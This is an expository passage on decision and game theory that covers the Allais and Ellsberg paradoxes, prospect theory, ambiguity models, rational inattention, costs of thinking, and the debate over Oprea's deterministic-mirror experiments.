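Osborne and Rubinstein's drivers never form a view of how likely other drivers are to yield. In models that depart less from expected utility, players do form such a view and choose the act with the highest value, but they calculate that value differently. In some of these models, players know the probabilities but weight outcomes by something other than those probabilities. In others, players face *ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty to which they do not assign a single probability. Both kinds of model began with puzzles about gambles that involve no other player.

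### Tickets and urns

Allais's two problems are easier to compare as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in thousands of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem: certain money | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| First problem: gamble | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Second problem: likelier prize | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Second problem: larger prize | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

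Within each problem, both options pay the same on tickets 12–100, so the independence axiom requires a person to ignore those tickets. The two problems are identical on the remaining tickets, so someone who takes the certain money in the first and the option with the larger prize in the second violates independence.

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 on the colours it names:

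| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Many people prefer a bet on "red" to one on "black", and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose odds they know. The first preference requires P(red) > P(black), and the second requires P(black) > P(red), so no probabilities fit both. The choices violate P2, Savage's version of independence, because the bets in each pair pay the same on yellow. Formenti considers these choices reasonable as well as common, at least when the stakes are high.

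### Three ways to value an act

Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory* explains Allais's choices by weighting probabilities. In its 1992 version, a gamble with gains x₁ (the best) to xₙ (the worst) and probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the value

V = Σᵢ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)] · u(xᵢ)

If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a function that exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, with w(0.10) = 0.186, w(0.11) = 0.195 and w(0.99) = 0.912. Suppose that $0, $500,000 and $2.5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3. The gamble in the first problem is then worth 0.186 × 1.3 + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1 = 0.97, less than the 1 from the certain money. In the second problem the larger prize wins, by 0.24 to 0.195. (Prospect theory also measures outcomes from a reference point, such as present wealth, and gives losses more weight than equal gains.)

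Ellsberg's choices need a different change, because weighting a probability is no help to someone who hasn't got one. In *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent has a set C of probability functions and judges each act by the worst of them:

V(a) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

If she considers every mixture of black and yellow possible, "red" guarantees her a one-in-three chance of winning and "black" guarantees nothing. "Black or yellow" guarantees two in three, and "red or yellow" only one in three.

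Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility*, also from 1989, replaces the probability function with a *capacity* v. A capacity gives each event a number from 0 to 1, and never gives a larger event less than a smaller one it contains, but the numbers for an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. If s₁ is the state in which act a turns out best and sₙ the one in which it turns out worst,

V(a) = Σᵢ [v({s₁, …, sᵢ}) − v({s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁})] · u(a, sᵢ)

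A capacity of 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for "black or yellow" helps reproduce the choices above. Rothe, who applies the theory to games, reports Schmeidler's proof that the Choquet and maxmin formulas agree whenever the capacity v expresses aversion to uncertainty, meaning that v(E) + v(F) never exceeds v(E and F) + v(E or F).

### A cautious hunter

Suppose a maxmin player in the Stag Hunt thinks the other hunter will go for the stag with a probability q between 0.4 and 0.8. Hunting the stag is worth 3q, which is at least 1.2. Hunting hares is worth 1 + q, which is at least 1.4, so she hunts hares. An expected-utility maximiser who settled on the midpoint, 0.6, would hunt the stag, because it would be worth 1.8 and hunting hares 1.6.

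An expected-utility maximiser with q = 0.4 would also hunt hares, so we can't tell from her choice alone how she made it. We could tell from how she values bets on the other hunter. She would put a value of 0.4 on a bet that pays 1 if he hunts the stag and 0.2 on a bet that pays 1 if he hunts hares, and no single probability of his hunting the stag gives both values.

It also shows up when she can randomise. In Hi-Lo, suppose she thinks the other player will choose High with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. High guarantees her an expected payoff of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, and Low guarantees 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Choosing High with probability 1/3 guarantees 2, so she strictly prefers to randomise, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. Mixing works as a hedge here because the two acts do badly in opposite cases. It doesn't in the Stag Hunt, because both acts are at their worst when the other hunter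 goes for hares.

### Players who won't toss a coin

Prospect theory can produce the opposite attitude. In one example, a seeker and a hider each choose the house or the garden. If they choose the same place, the hider pays the seeker $20 in the house or $10 in the garden. Otherwise he pays nothing. If both care only about average winnings, each goes to the house with probability 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

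The seeker now has the weighting function w(p) = p², which makes her pessimistic, and her utility equals her winnings. If the hider is in the house with probability 0.414, looking in the house is worth 20 × 0.414² = 3.43 to her, and looking in the garden is worth 10 × 0.586² = 3.43. Tossing a coin to decide is worth only 2.93. So she would pay to avoid the coin toss even when she values the two places equally.

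This game has no Nash equilibrium, because the seeker always chooses one place with certainty. The hider would then choose the other, and she would want to follow him. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, proved that games of this form have no equilibrium if even one player strictly dislikes randomising. The version with equal prizes is an exception. If both players choose each place half the time, the seeker has an even chance of winning whatever she does, so randomising adds no risk.

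Crawford restores equilibrium by dropping the requirement that a player be as uncertain about her own act as the other player is. An *equilibrium in beliefs* is a pair of probability distributions, one for each player's act. Each distribution is the other player's belief about that act, and it gives positive probability only to strategies that are best for the player who is acting. In the example, the hider thinks the seeker will look in the house with probability 1/3, and she thinks he is in the house with probability 0.414. She knows where she will look, but his uncertainty about it is enough to keep him indifferent.

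Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game in which the players know the game and have continuous preferences. If nobody dislikes randomising, it coincides with Nash equilibrium. Aumann had already interpreted mixed strategies as beliefs. For expected-utility maximisers, the existence of an equilibrium does not depend on that interpretation, but here it does. The beliefs still have to be common knowledge, so Colman could again ask how the players came to hold them.

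Many people seem to dislike randomising. Crawford describes an experiment by Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang in which people ranked two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Forty-five percent of the rankings conflicted with independence, and of those, 41% showed a dislike of mixing and the rest showed a taste for it. An expected-utility maximiser can also appear to dislike mixing if she has to prepare before she knows the outcome, for instance if she must dress before a coin toss decides whether she will be in the garden or the house. If a model leaves out her choice of clothes, she will wrongly appear to violate independence.

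### Equilibrium under ambiguity

The seeker has ordinary probabilities and departs from expected utility only in how she weights outcomes. Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, instead replaced the players' probabilities with capacities. In their equilibrium, each player has a capacity over the other's acts, and every act in its support must maximise the other's Choquet expected utility. In Kin Chung Lo's 1996 version, each player has a set of probabilities and follows the maxmin rule.

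Rothe's variant is the easiest to calculate. Each player thinks that the other is rational with probability 1 − ε. She expects a rational opponent to play the equilibrium strategy, and prepares for the worst from an irrational one. She therefore maximises

(1 − ε) · u(her strategy, equilibrium strategy) + ε · (the worst her strategy could bring)

In the Stag Hunt, if rational hunters hunt the stag, joining them is worth 3(1 − ε) and hunting hares is worth 2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε. Hunting the stag together is therefore an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/2. Hunting hares together is an equilibrium for every ε.

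Caution can also lead players to choose acts that common knowledge of rationality rules out. Suppose the other hunter is allergic to hare, so that a rational hunter in his place would go for the stag whatever he expected. Suppose also that anyone who hunts a stag alone is injured, an outcome worth −10. The stag is then the first hunter's only rationalizable choice. But with ε = 0.1 it is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 to her, while hares are worth 1.9, so she hunts hares. Dow and Werlang also found an example in which players choose a maxmin strategy that is not rationalizable. An expected-utility maximiser who gave her partner a 10% chance of hunting hares would make the same choice as the cautious hunter. But Rothe's player does not have to assign probabilities to the acts of an irrational opponent, about whom she may know nothing.

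Grant, Meneghel and Tourky (2016), in *Savage games*, use neither probabilities nor numerical payoffs. They illustrate this by adding people to Savage's omelette example. Leonard has broken five good eggs when the doorbell rings, and his flatmate Jimmie takes over. Jimmie must choose whether to break the sixth egg into the bowl or a saucer. The caller is either the landlord or Jane, whom Leonard likes. If it is Jane, Leonard must decide whether to invite her in. Neither man knows whether the egg is rotten, and Leonard doesn't know whether Jimmie envies the romance. The eight states are the possible combinations of the egg's condition, the caller's identity and Jimmie's feelings.

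A strategy is a plan that assigns an act to every state, as in Savage's theory, except that it can vary only with what the player can observe. Jimmie's strategy can depend on his own envy but not on the egg, which he cannot observe. Each man ranks the possible pairs of strategies, and in equilibrium neither would rather switch strategies, given the other's choice.

Grant and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, without requiring players to randomise, under conditions similar to Savage's, including a version of the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a player with two best plans can follow one in some states she can distinguish and the other elsewhere, and still do as well as possible. Their framework includes Harsanyi's games of types and games where players have several priors. It assumes less about players, but predicting their choices takes more information because one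 must know how they rank whole plans. Grant and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of observing such rankings.

### Is another person like Ellsberg's urn?

These equilibrium models assume that people treat an unknown opponent much as they treat Ellsberg's urn. To test this, an experimenter has to separate dislike of ambiguity from pessimism about the opponent, because both can lead to the same choice.

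Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2018), in *Trust as a decision under ambiguity*, measured attitudes to ambiguity among 182 students playing a trust game. The first player can take €10 for each player or trust her partner, who then chooses between €15 each, €10 for her and €18 for himself, or €8 for her and €22 for himself. The students also compared bets on the partner's choice with bets at known odds. If a student finds "€15 if he shares equally" as good as a 30% chance of €15, her *matching probability* for that choice is 0.3. An expected-utility maximiser's matching probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Someone who dislikes ambiguity has a lower total, however trustworthy she thinks people are.

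The median student was neutral towards ambiguity, but an increase of one standard deviation in ambiguity aversion lowered the predicted chance that a student would trust their partner by 8 percentage points. A more common departure from expected utility was *insensitivity*, the tendency to treat likely and unlikely events too similarly. The more insensitive students were, the less their beliefs about their partner affected whether they trusted that partner.

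*Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (Li, Turmunkh and Wakker, 2020) compared three sources of ambiguity. It assigned 248 students to bet on a card from a deck of unknown composition, on which snack a partner would pick, or on a partner's choice in the trust game. On an index where 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum, aversion averaged 0.07 for the cards, 0.01 for the snacks and −0.05 for the trust game, and only the figure for the cards differed significantly from zero. Insensitivity was 0.20 for both cards and snacks, and 0.28 for the trust game. The 80 students in the trust-game group were also in the earlier sample, so the two studies are not independent.

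Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, asked people what sure amount they valued as much as playing a stag hunt, a market-entry game, or lotteries with the same payoffs and known or unknown odds. Most people were pessimistic about getting the outcome they wanted in the stag hunt, where an act pays more if the other player matches it. Most were optimistic in the entry game, where matching pays less. On average, people neither liked nor disliked having the uncertainty come from another person.

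These results are hard to reconcile with the maxmin rule, which makes a player pessimistic in both games. The rule also doesn't fit insensitivity, which makes people too keen on unlikely events as well as too wary of likely ones. A capacity can represent both tendencies, but it then no longer represents the kind of uncertainty aversion under which the Choquet and maxmin formulas agree.

### Plans that don't last

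A serious objection to all these preferences is that they can lead a person to abandon her plans. Suppose the maxmin agent holds the bet on "red or yellow", and a dealer offers to swap it for "black or yellow" for $1. She accepts, because this raises her guaranteed chance of winning from one in three to two in three. Someone draws a ball, and the dealer tells her whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins. If it isn't, she updates every probability in her set by Bayes' rule. Black now has a probability between 0 and 2/3, and red between 1/3 and 1, so she pays another $1 to swap black for red. She ends up with what her original bet would have paid, minus $1 if the ball is yellow and $2 if it isn't.

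Changing the updating rule doesn't solve her problem. Rothe uses the Dempster–Shafer rule, which extends Bayes' rule to capacities. With the capacity given earlier for Ellsberg's urn, she prefers black under this rule once she knows that the ball isn't yellow. When yellow pays, that matches her plan. But when yellow pays nothing, she plans to choose red and then switches to black. Once yellow is ruled out, both problems leave her with the same choice between red and black, although she planned to choose differently in each. She must therefore break one of her plans unless her choice still depends on what yellow would have paid.

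One reply is that she can look ahead, like the coffee drinker facing the money pump. If she knows she will swap black for red, she won't pay for the first swap. This saves her money but leaves her with a bet she likes less than "black or yellow". She would even pay the dealer not to tell her about the ball, since without that news she could keep the bet she wants.

The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen replied that what yellow would have paid should still matter. She chose "black or yellow" because its odds were known, and she bore the risk on yellow as part of that bet, so she can consistently stay with black, keeping her plan and losing nothing. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments rest on the opposite assumption, that only what she can still get should guide her. Li and colleagues cite many experiments in which people violate that assumption. These experiments support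 Machina's view as a description of behaviour but don't show that such people are rational. Accepting the reply also makes games with several moves harder to analyse, because game theorists usually solve them backwards, treating each later choice on its own. Dow and Werlang found that this method fails under ambiguity even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice.

For gambles with known odds, the objection applies to only some departures from expected utility. Someone who prefers a coin toss between two lotteries to either lottery will pay for the toss, but once it has given her one of them, she would rather toss again. Crawford reports a proof by Jerry Green that people with this preference can be led through a series of gambles that leaves them worse off than if they had refused them all. Green's argument doesn't apply to people who dislike randomising, like the seeker, although they are the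 ones for whom a Nash equilibrium may not exist.

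## Can costs of thinking save expected utility?

Someone who violates the axioms may have unusual preferences, or she may have ordinary ones and be avoiding the effort of calculation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) gives the example of a person who is asked whether a long odd number is prime. She gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining to answer. If calculation takes no effort, as the standard theory assumes, she should always work out the answer. But most people would probably decline if the number were long enough. If avoiding the work is worth more than $1 to her, declining maximises her utility, unless she is already more than 99.9% sure of the answer.

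A defender of expected utility can argue that many other errors come from a maximiser saving effort. To test that claim, we need to know how much effort thinking takes and how people decide how much thinking to do.

### Paying for attention

In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of *rational inattention*, in which people choose what to learn and pay more the more it reduces their uncertainty. In 2015 Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, applied it to choices from a list of options. Their agent starts with a prior and picks any source of information she likes, however noisy. She then updates by Bayes' rule and takes the act with the highest expected payoff. Her uncertainty is the *entropy* of her beliefs,

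H = −Σₛ P(s) · ln P(s)

which is 0 if she is certain and ln 2, or about 0.69, if she thinks two states equally likely. She pays λ for each unit of entropy that she expects to remove. This is like paying a fixed price per question when learning by asking yes-or-no questions.

Matějka and McKay prove that, in state s, she should choose act a with probability

P(a | s) = P₀(a) · exp(u(a, s)/λ) / Σ_b P₀(b) · exp(u(b, s)/λ)

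where P₀(a) is her *default*, the overall probability that she chooses a, averaged across the states. This resembles the logit rule in quantal response equilibrium, except that a high λ there meant precise choices and here means expensive attention.

Suppose a traveller doesn't know which of two buses is fast and which is slow, so her defaults are 1/2 each. The fast bus is worth 1 to her and the slow one 0. With λ = 0.5, she takes the fast bus with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Learning enough to be right that often reduces her expected payoff by 0.16, from 0.88 to 0.72. Making certain would reduce it by 0.35, from 1 to 0.65, and choosing without looking would give her 0.5. If the fast bus were worth 2, she would look more carefully and take it 98% of the time.

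The defaults follow from the prior, the payoffs and λ, so the modeller can't choose them freely. If the traveller starts out 70% sure that the red bus is the fast one, her default for red is 76%. She then takes the fast bus 96% of the time when it is red, but only 70% of the time when it is blue. If she starts out more than 88% sure, she boards the red bus without looking.

This model avoids a fault of the ordinary logit rule, which makes a driver more likely to yield if he can do so by either braking or swerving, because a rationally inattentive agent who knows that two acts have the same result treats them as one. Adding an option can also make an agent more likely to choose an existing one, which can't happen if people just add a random error to each payoff. For example, an investor may keep her money in cash because studying a share isn't worth the effort. If she can also bet heavily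 on the share falling, she has a reason to study it, and she may buy it because of what she learns.

Such people make mistakes and choose erratically, but their probabilities are coherent and they maximise expected utility once the cost of attention counts as part of the outcome.

### Choosing a program

Rational inattention models deduct utility when the traveller gathers facts about the buses, but not when she calculates. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, allow for limited calculation by asking which program an agent should run. An agent is *bounded optimal* if no other program its machine could run would bring higher expected utility in the same environment. The program need not calculate expected utilities. Simon's house seller lost only $125 on average by accepting the first offer of 16 or more, so that rule may be the better program if working out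 the best policy would cost her more than $125.

Russell and Subramanian, who work on artificial intelligence, show that for some kinds of machine a designer can find the best program efficiently. They also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would match the best program once its own machine was made faster by some fixed factor.

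In 2020 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a similar approach for psychology, *resource-rational analysis*. The researcher first describes the problem that a mental process solves, then lists the procedures the mind could plausibly use and works out which best balances accuracy against the time and computation it requires. If people's behaviour doesn't match that procedure, the researcher revises the assumptions about the mind and repeats the analysis.

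For example, suppose someone chooses between two options by imagining cases and going with the majority, and each case favours the better option with probability 0.7. She is right 70% of the time if she imagines one case, 78% with three and 84% with five. If being right is worth 1 and the effort of imagining each case subtracts 0.05, she should imagine only one. If it subtracts 0.02, she should imagine five. So a mind that draws only a few samples, as in the Bayesian sampler, may be using its time well.

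Both approaches defend less of expected utility than rational inattention does. A bounded-optimal agent may satisfice or violate the axioms, and Camara's results suggest that she sometimes should. The program she runs is the one that maximises expected utility, but she may not have chosen it herself.

### Deciding how to decide

If thinking is costly, so is deciding how much to think. The traveller picked the best of all possible sources of information about the buses, which is harder than picking a bus. If solving that problem also takes effort, she must first decide how much effort to spend on it, which itself takes effort, and so on without end.

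Halpern and Pass stop this regress by assuming that players lose utility by running a program, but not by finding out which program is best. They defend this assumption for players with enough experience to know how each program behaves. It is more plausible for someone who catches the same bus every morning than for someone buying her first house. A bounded-optimal agent avoids the regress if evolution or a designer chose her program, but she may then be badly prepared for situations unlike those the program was chosen for.

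The economist Barton Lipman proposed a more general answer in 1991. He included every level of decision in the agent's problem: what to do, how to decide what to do, how to decide that, and so on. Under certain conditions, this sequence has a *fixed point*, a set of options so rich that deciding how to choose from it adds no new options. The agent's choice from that set is then optimal, given how she sees her problem. Harsanyi's types similarly put an endless series of beliefs about beliefs into a single object.

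Lipman's answer assumes that the agent's preferences at different levels fit together and that she chooses optimally from the final set. That set is far more complicated than the original problem, so nobody could survey it. So although he shows that the idea of an optimal choice by a limited agent is consistent, his agent again chooses only *as if* she had solved the problem.

Doubts about mathematics create a different difficulty. Halpern and Pass describe a player who is unsure whether a number is prime by using two states of the world, one in which it is prime and one in which it isn't, although only one of them is possible. Like Hacking's agent, she can still maximise expected utility, but she lacks the coherent probabilities that Savage required.

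### Finding a way to refute it

Costs of thinking can explain any behaviour if a researcher can choose the costs after seeing it. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their framework can account for any strategy by assigning a high enough cost to switching to another. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know aren't the best because changing is a nuisance. Rational inattention has a similar problem. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a single prior, the theory can produce the same choices as any model that adds random errors to payoffs, given a suitable cost of information.

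In 2015 Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean found two tests that don't depend on the form of the cost. The researcher has to know what each act pays in each state, and how often people choose it there. Suppose someone guesses whether a hidden coin shows heads or tails. If the coin shows tails 60% of the times she says "heads", she would do better to say "tails" on all those occasions, so she isn't using her information well, however much effort it took to get.

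Caplin and Dean's other test compares different problems. Suppose she guesses correctly 90% of the time for a prize of $10 but only 70% of the time for a prize of $100. One guess of each kind earns her an average of 9 + 70 = $79. If she had swapped the attention she gave the two guesses, she would have averaged 7 + 90 = $97 for the same total effort. No cost of attention can explain this if she prefers $100 to $10. Caplin and Dean proved that if someone's choices pass both tests, some cost of information explains them.

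The entropy formula makes narrower predictions. Suppose one act brings a pen, another a T-shirt, and a third a prize that varies with the state. Matějka and McKay's agent may choose the pen more often than the T-shirt, but the ratio between them must stay the same whatever the third prize turns out to be. Dean and Nathaniel Neligh later found in experiments that people are more attentive when the stakes are higher, but not in the way the entropy formula predicts.

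### A charge for randomising

Costs of thinking can cause problems in games even if every player is a maximiser. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the only Nash equilibrium is for each player to choose each act a third of the time. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff if the player's program always makes the same choice, and 2 if it randomises.

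Against any strategy the opponent might use, at least one fixed choice earns as much on average as randomising does, and avoids the extra charge for randomising. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both make fixed choices, at least one of them could win by changing her choice. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, however small the charge is.

The same problem arises if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and players randomise by tossing coins. Two tosses have four equally likely results, so a player can assign one to each of the three acts and toss again if she gets the fourth. But she may keep getting the fourth result until her free steps run out. No fixed number of tosses gives a probability of exactly 1/3, because the number of equally likely results is always a power of 2. She can get extremely close, though, so if players don't change strategy for a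 tiny gain, the game again has a solution in practice.

Halpern and Pass regard the missing equilibrium as a merit of their framework. They point out that people find it hard to behave randomly, and that champions at rock-paper-scissors evidently don't choose each act a third of the time, since that would give them no advantage over anyone. They also prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, one of which is that randomising is free. Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs offers another solution. If each player thinks the other is equally likely to choose rock, paper or scissors, each can make a fixed choice without having to randomise.

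Costs of thinking can also create equilibria. Halpern and Pass consider a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round and cheating a cooperator gives the cheater 5. In the ordinary theory, the only equilibrium is for both players to cheat in every round. Suppose both play *tit for tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The only profitable deviation is to cheat in the final round, for a gain of 2, which requires keeping count of the rounds. If there are 100 rounds and a player values each round 5% less than the one before, the gain is worth only about 0.01 to her at the start. If keeping count costs more than that, tit for tat is an equilibrium.

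### Difficulty or taste?

Allais's problems give the odds, so people facing them have nothing to find out about the world. To explain their choices by costs of thinking, a defender of expected utility has to say that they find it hard to work out what the gambles are worth to them.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber looked for signs of this difficulty in a study published in 2023, by asking people to value gambles and then to say how sure they were that their true valuation was close to the one they had given. They called doubt about this *cognitive uncertainty*. People who were less sure treated different probabilities more alike, overvaluing long shots and undervaluing likely wins. When Enke and Graeber made the gambles harder to evaluate, people became less sure and their valuations shifted in the same direction.

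One explanation is that people move towards a middling answer when they are unsure. If someone gives 70% weight to the stated probability and 30% to one half, she will treat a 10% chance as 22% and a 90% chance as 78%. This looks much like the weighting function in prospect theory, but she may have no special taste for long shots.

However, people may lack confidence for other reasons. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) found in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* that people often say they are unsure of a choice because they don't know whether the gamble will turn out well, or because they like both options about equally. In their experiments, less confident people responded more strongly to changes in risky options.

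In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to separate difficulty from risk by removing the risk. People in the experiments valued sets of 100 boxes containing money. For example, 90 boxes might contain $25 each and the other ten nothing. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a *deterministic mirror*, she received the average of all the boxes, in this example $22.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever her attitude to risk.

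People valued the mirrors much like the lotteries. In both, they overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones, and did the opposite with losses. These errors were on average 97% as large with mirrors as with lotteries. The tendency to give losses more weight than gains was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors of these kinds with mirrors also tended to make larger ones with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). If these patterns came from attitudes to risk, people should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did.

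### Confused participants

Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) summarises a reanalysis of Oprea's data by Wu, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka. They found 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

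Simonsohn reports on his blog, Data Colada, that 21% of participants in Oprea's experiments gave incoherent answers, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. For example, some valued a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance. Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose that 70% of people correctly value the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 at $2.50, and that the rest choose numbers at random between $0 and $25. The average valuation is then $5.50. For the mirror of a 90% chance, it is $19.50 instead of $22.50. People thus seem to overvalue the unlikely prize and undervalue the likely one, although the median answer is correct in both cases.

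Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that errors fell sharply as people went through them. Excluding anyone who made even one error therefore discards many people who understood the task by the time it began. Among people who made no errors on the questions, average valuations of the mirrors still followed prospect theory, and errors on mirrors still predicted errors on lotteries. About three-quarters of the mistakes on mirrors were in the direction prospect theory predicts, both in this group and among all participants.

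The reply shows that the result of the reanalysis depends on using medians, but it doesn't rule out careless answers. Someone who picks a number at random for the mirror of a 10% chance will overvalue it nine times in ten, so random answers also tend to err in the direction prospect theory predicts. They can also produce the correlation if the same people answer carelessly in both versions.

Asking people to choose between two options avoids this bias, because random choices would split evenly. But experiments that do this have produced conflicting results. Simonsohn reports that in a new experiment by Wu, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when choosing lotteries, but showed no such difference when choosing mirrors. Oprea's 2024 paper cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over mirrors were nearly identical to choices over lotteries.

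### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from people who understand the task. If they value riskless options correctly but still violate the axioms in equally simple choices between gambles, difficulty is a poor explanation for the violations. But if the violations disappear as the choices become easier, there is a strong case for expected utility with costs of thinking.

Bernheim and colleagues came close to such a test in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They studied aversion to small risks and the *common ratio effect*, a close relative of Allais's problem. For example, someone may prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in each. When they made the absence of risk clearer, or looked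 only at tasks that people had understood, both patterns became much weaker in the riskless tasks but remained strong in the risky ones.

These results favour taste over difficulty as the explanation for violations of expected utility, at least for simple gambles. They aren't conclusive, because people who passed the comprehension checks still made many objectively poor choices in the riskless tasks, so they may have misjudged the gambles too. A stronger experiment would also require each person to choose correctly in riskless tasks as hard as the risky ones, then test whether their violations persist with more time and more money at stake.

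The theory also needs to make successful predictions. A researcher could estimate a person's cost of thinking from puzzles with known answers, then use it to predict how often she will violate independence and how much less often she will do so when the stakes are ten times higher. If those predictions failed, the researcher could still fit a new cost to each task, but that cost would only describe her choices, not predict them.

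## Can another player's choice be treated as an uncertain event?

Even a player who could think without effort would need probabilities for what the others will do. Defenders of expected utility say that she can treat another person's choice like any other uncertain event, such as whether an egg is rotten. She assigns it a probability and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Colman objected that she can't derive that probability from the game and the players' rationality alone. But she might get it from other sources, such as psychology, imagination or long experience of the same opponent.

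### The exchange of 1982

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Kadane and Larkey argued that a player should maximise expected utility given her probabilities for the others' moves, and that no principle of rationality determines what those probabilities should be. As Levi (1998) explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they regarded it as an empirical question whether the other players are rational, or think that she is. She should therefore use psychology and everything she knows about how the others have behaved. Rational players who follow this advice need not end up in a Nash equilibrium.

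This view changes which features of a game are important. Game theorists usually separate games of pure conflict from games with shared interests, and two-player games from games with more players. Kadane and Larkey thought these distinctions mattered little, presumably because in every case the player maximises expected utility given her beliefs. They gave more weight to whether people play a game once or repeatedly.

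Harsanyi replied the same year, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that Kadane and Larkey were discarding important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Suppose only 30% of hunters in a district go for the stag, but one hunter's partner today is allergic to hare. If she relies on the 30%, she will hunt hares. If she thinks about what her partner wants, she will expect him to go for the stag and will join him. Harsanyi believed the theory of rational play was useful even against imperfect players, as a starting point for guessing what they would do.

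Kadane and Larkey can accept the allergy as evidence, since they want the player to use whatever she knows about her partner. The disagreement matters more when his rationality doesn't settle what he will do, as in the ordinary Stag Hunt. Harsanyi then needs a further theory of which equilibrium rational players choose, whereas Kadane and Larkey can ask what hunters usually do. Overestimating other players' rationality can also make a player lose, as it would have for anyone who wrote 0 in the first round of Nagel's guessing game.

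Kadane and Larkey were closer to Harsanyi on how to predict real people than it first seemed. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) quote Harsanyi's concession, in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, that if the players' rationality is uncertain, a theory of their choices needs "an empirically supported psychological theory". Kadane and Larkey replied that their differences with him were not as profound as they might appear.

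### When a new option changes the opponent

Kadane and Larkey assumed that beliefs about other people can be probabilities of the kind Savage described. In *Is Bayesian Rationality Compatible with Strategic Rationality?*, Mariotti (1995) disputed this. He proved that two of Savage's less controversial axioms, ordering and dominance, conflict with some elementary principles of game theory. Dominance requires an agent to prefer an act that turns out better whatever happens.

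A small game shows how such a conflict can arise. Its payoffs come from an example in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), with Row's payoff listed first.

| Row's act | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| C | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |
| D | 4, 1 | 1, 3 |

Suppose Row can choose only A, B or C. C is better for her than B whatever Column does, so she won't choose B. Column can work this out, and he does better with Left against both A and C. Row therefore expects Left and chooses A.

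If D replaces C, Row does better with D than with A whatever Column does. Column therefore expects Row to choose B or D, and he does better with Right against either. Row expects Column to choose Right, and so chooses B.

Row never chooses C or D, but having them available reverses her choice between A and B. This reversal assumes only that players avoid dominated acts and expect each other to do so. Savage's agent can't reverse her preference in this way, because she has a single ranking of acts that doesn't depend on what else is available. The problem arises for Row because giving her another act changes what Column expects of her, and so what he does, whereas giving the cook another way to handle an egg doesn't affect whether the egg is rotten.

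Mariotti concluded that Savage's division of a problem into states and acts itself conflicts with strategic reasoning. A defender can reply that "Left" and "Right" are poor descriptions of the states. If a state is Column's whole plan, such as "Left if C is available and Right if D is", choosing A when C is available is a different act from choosing A when D is available, and Row's choices no longer contradict each other. But Row's choice in one game then reveals little about her preferences in another. Her probabilities also become harder to discover by offering her bets, because Column might respond to a bet if he knew about it.

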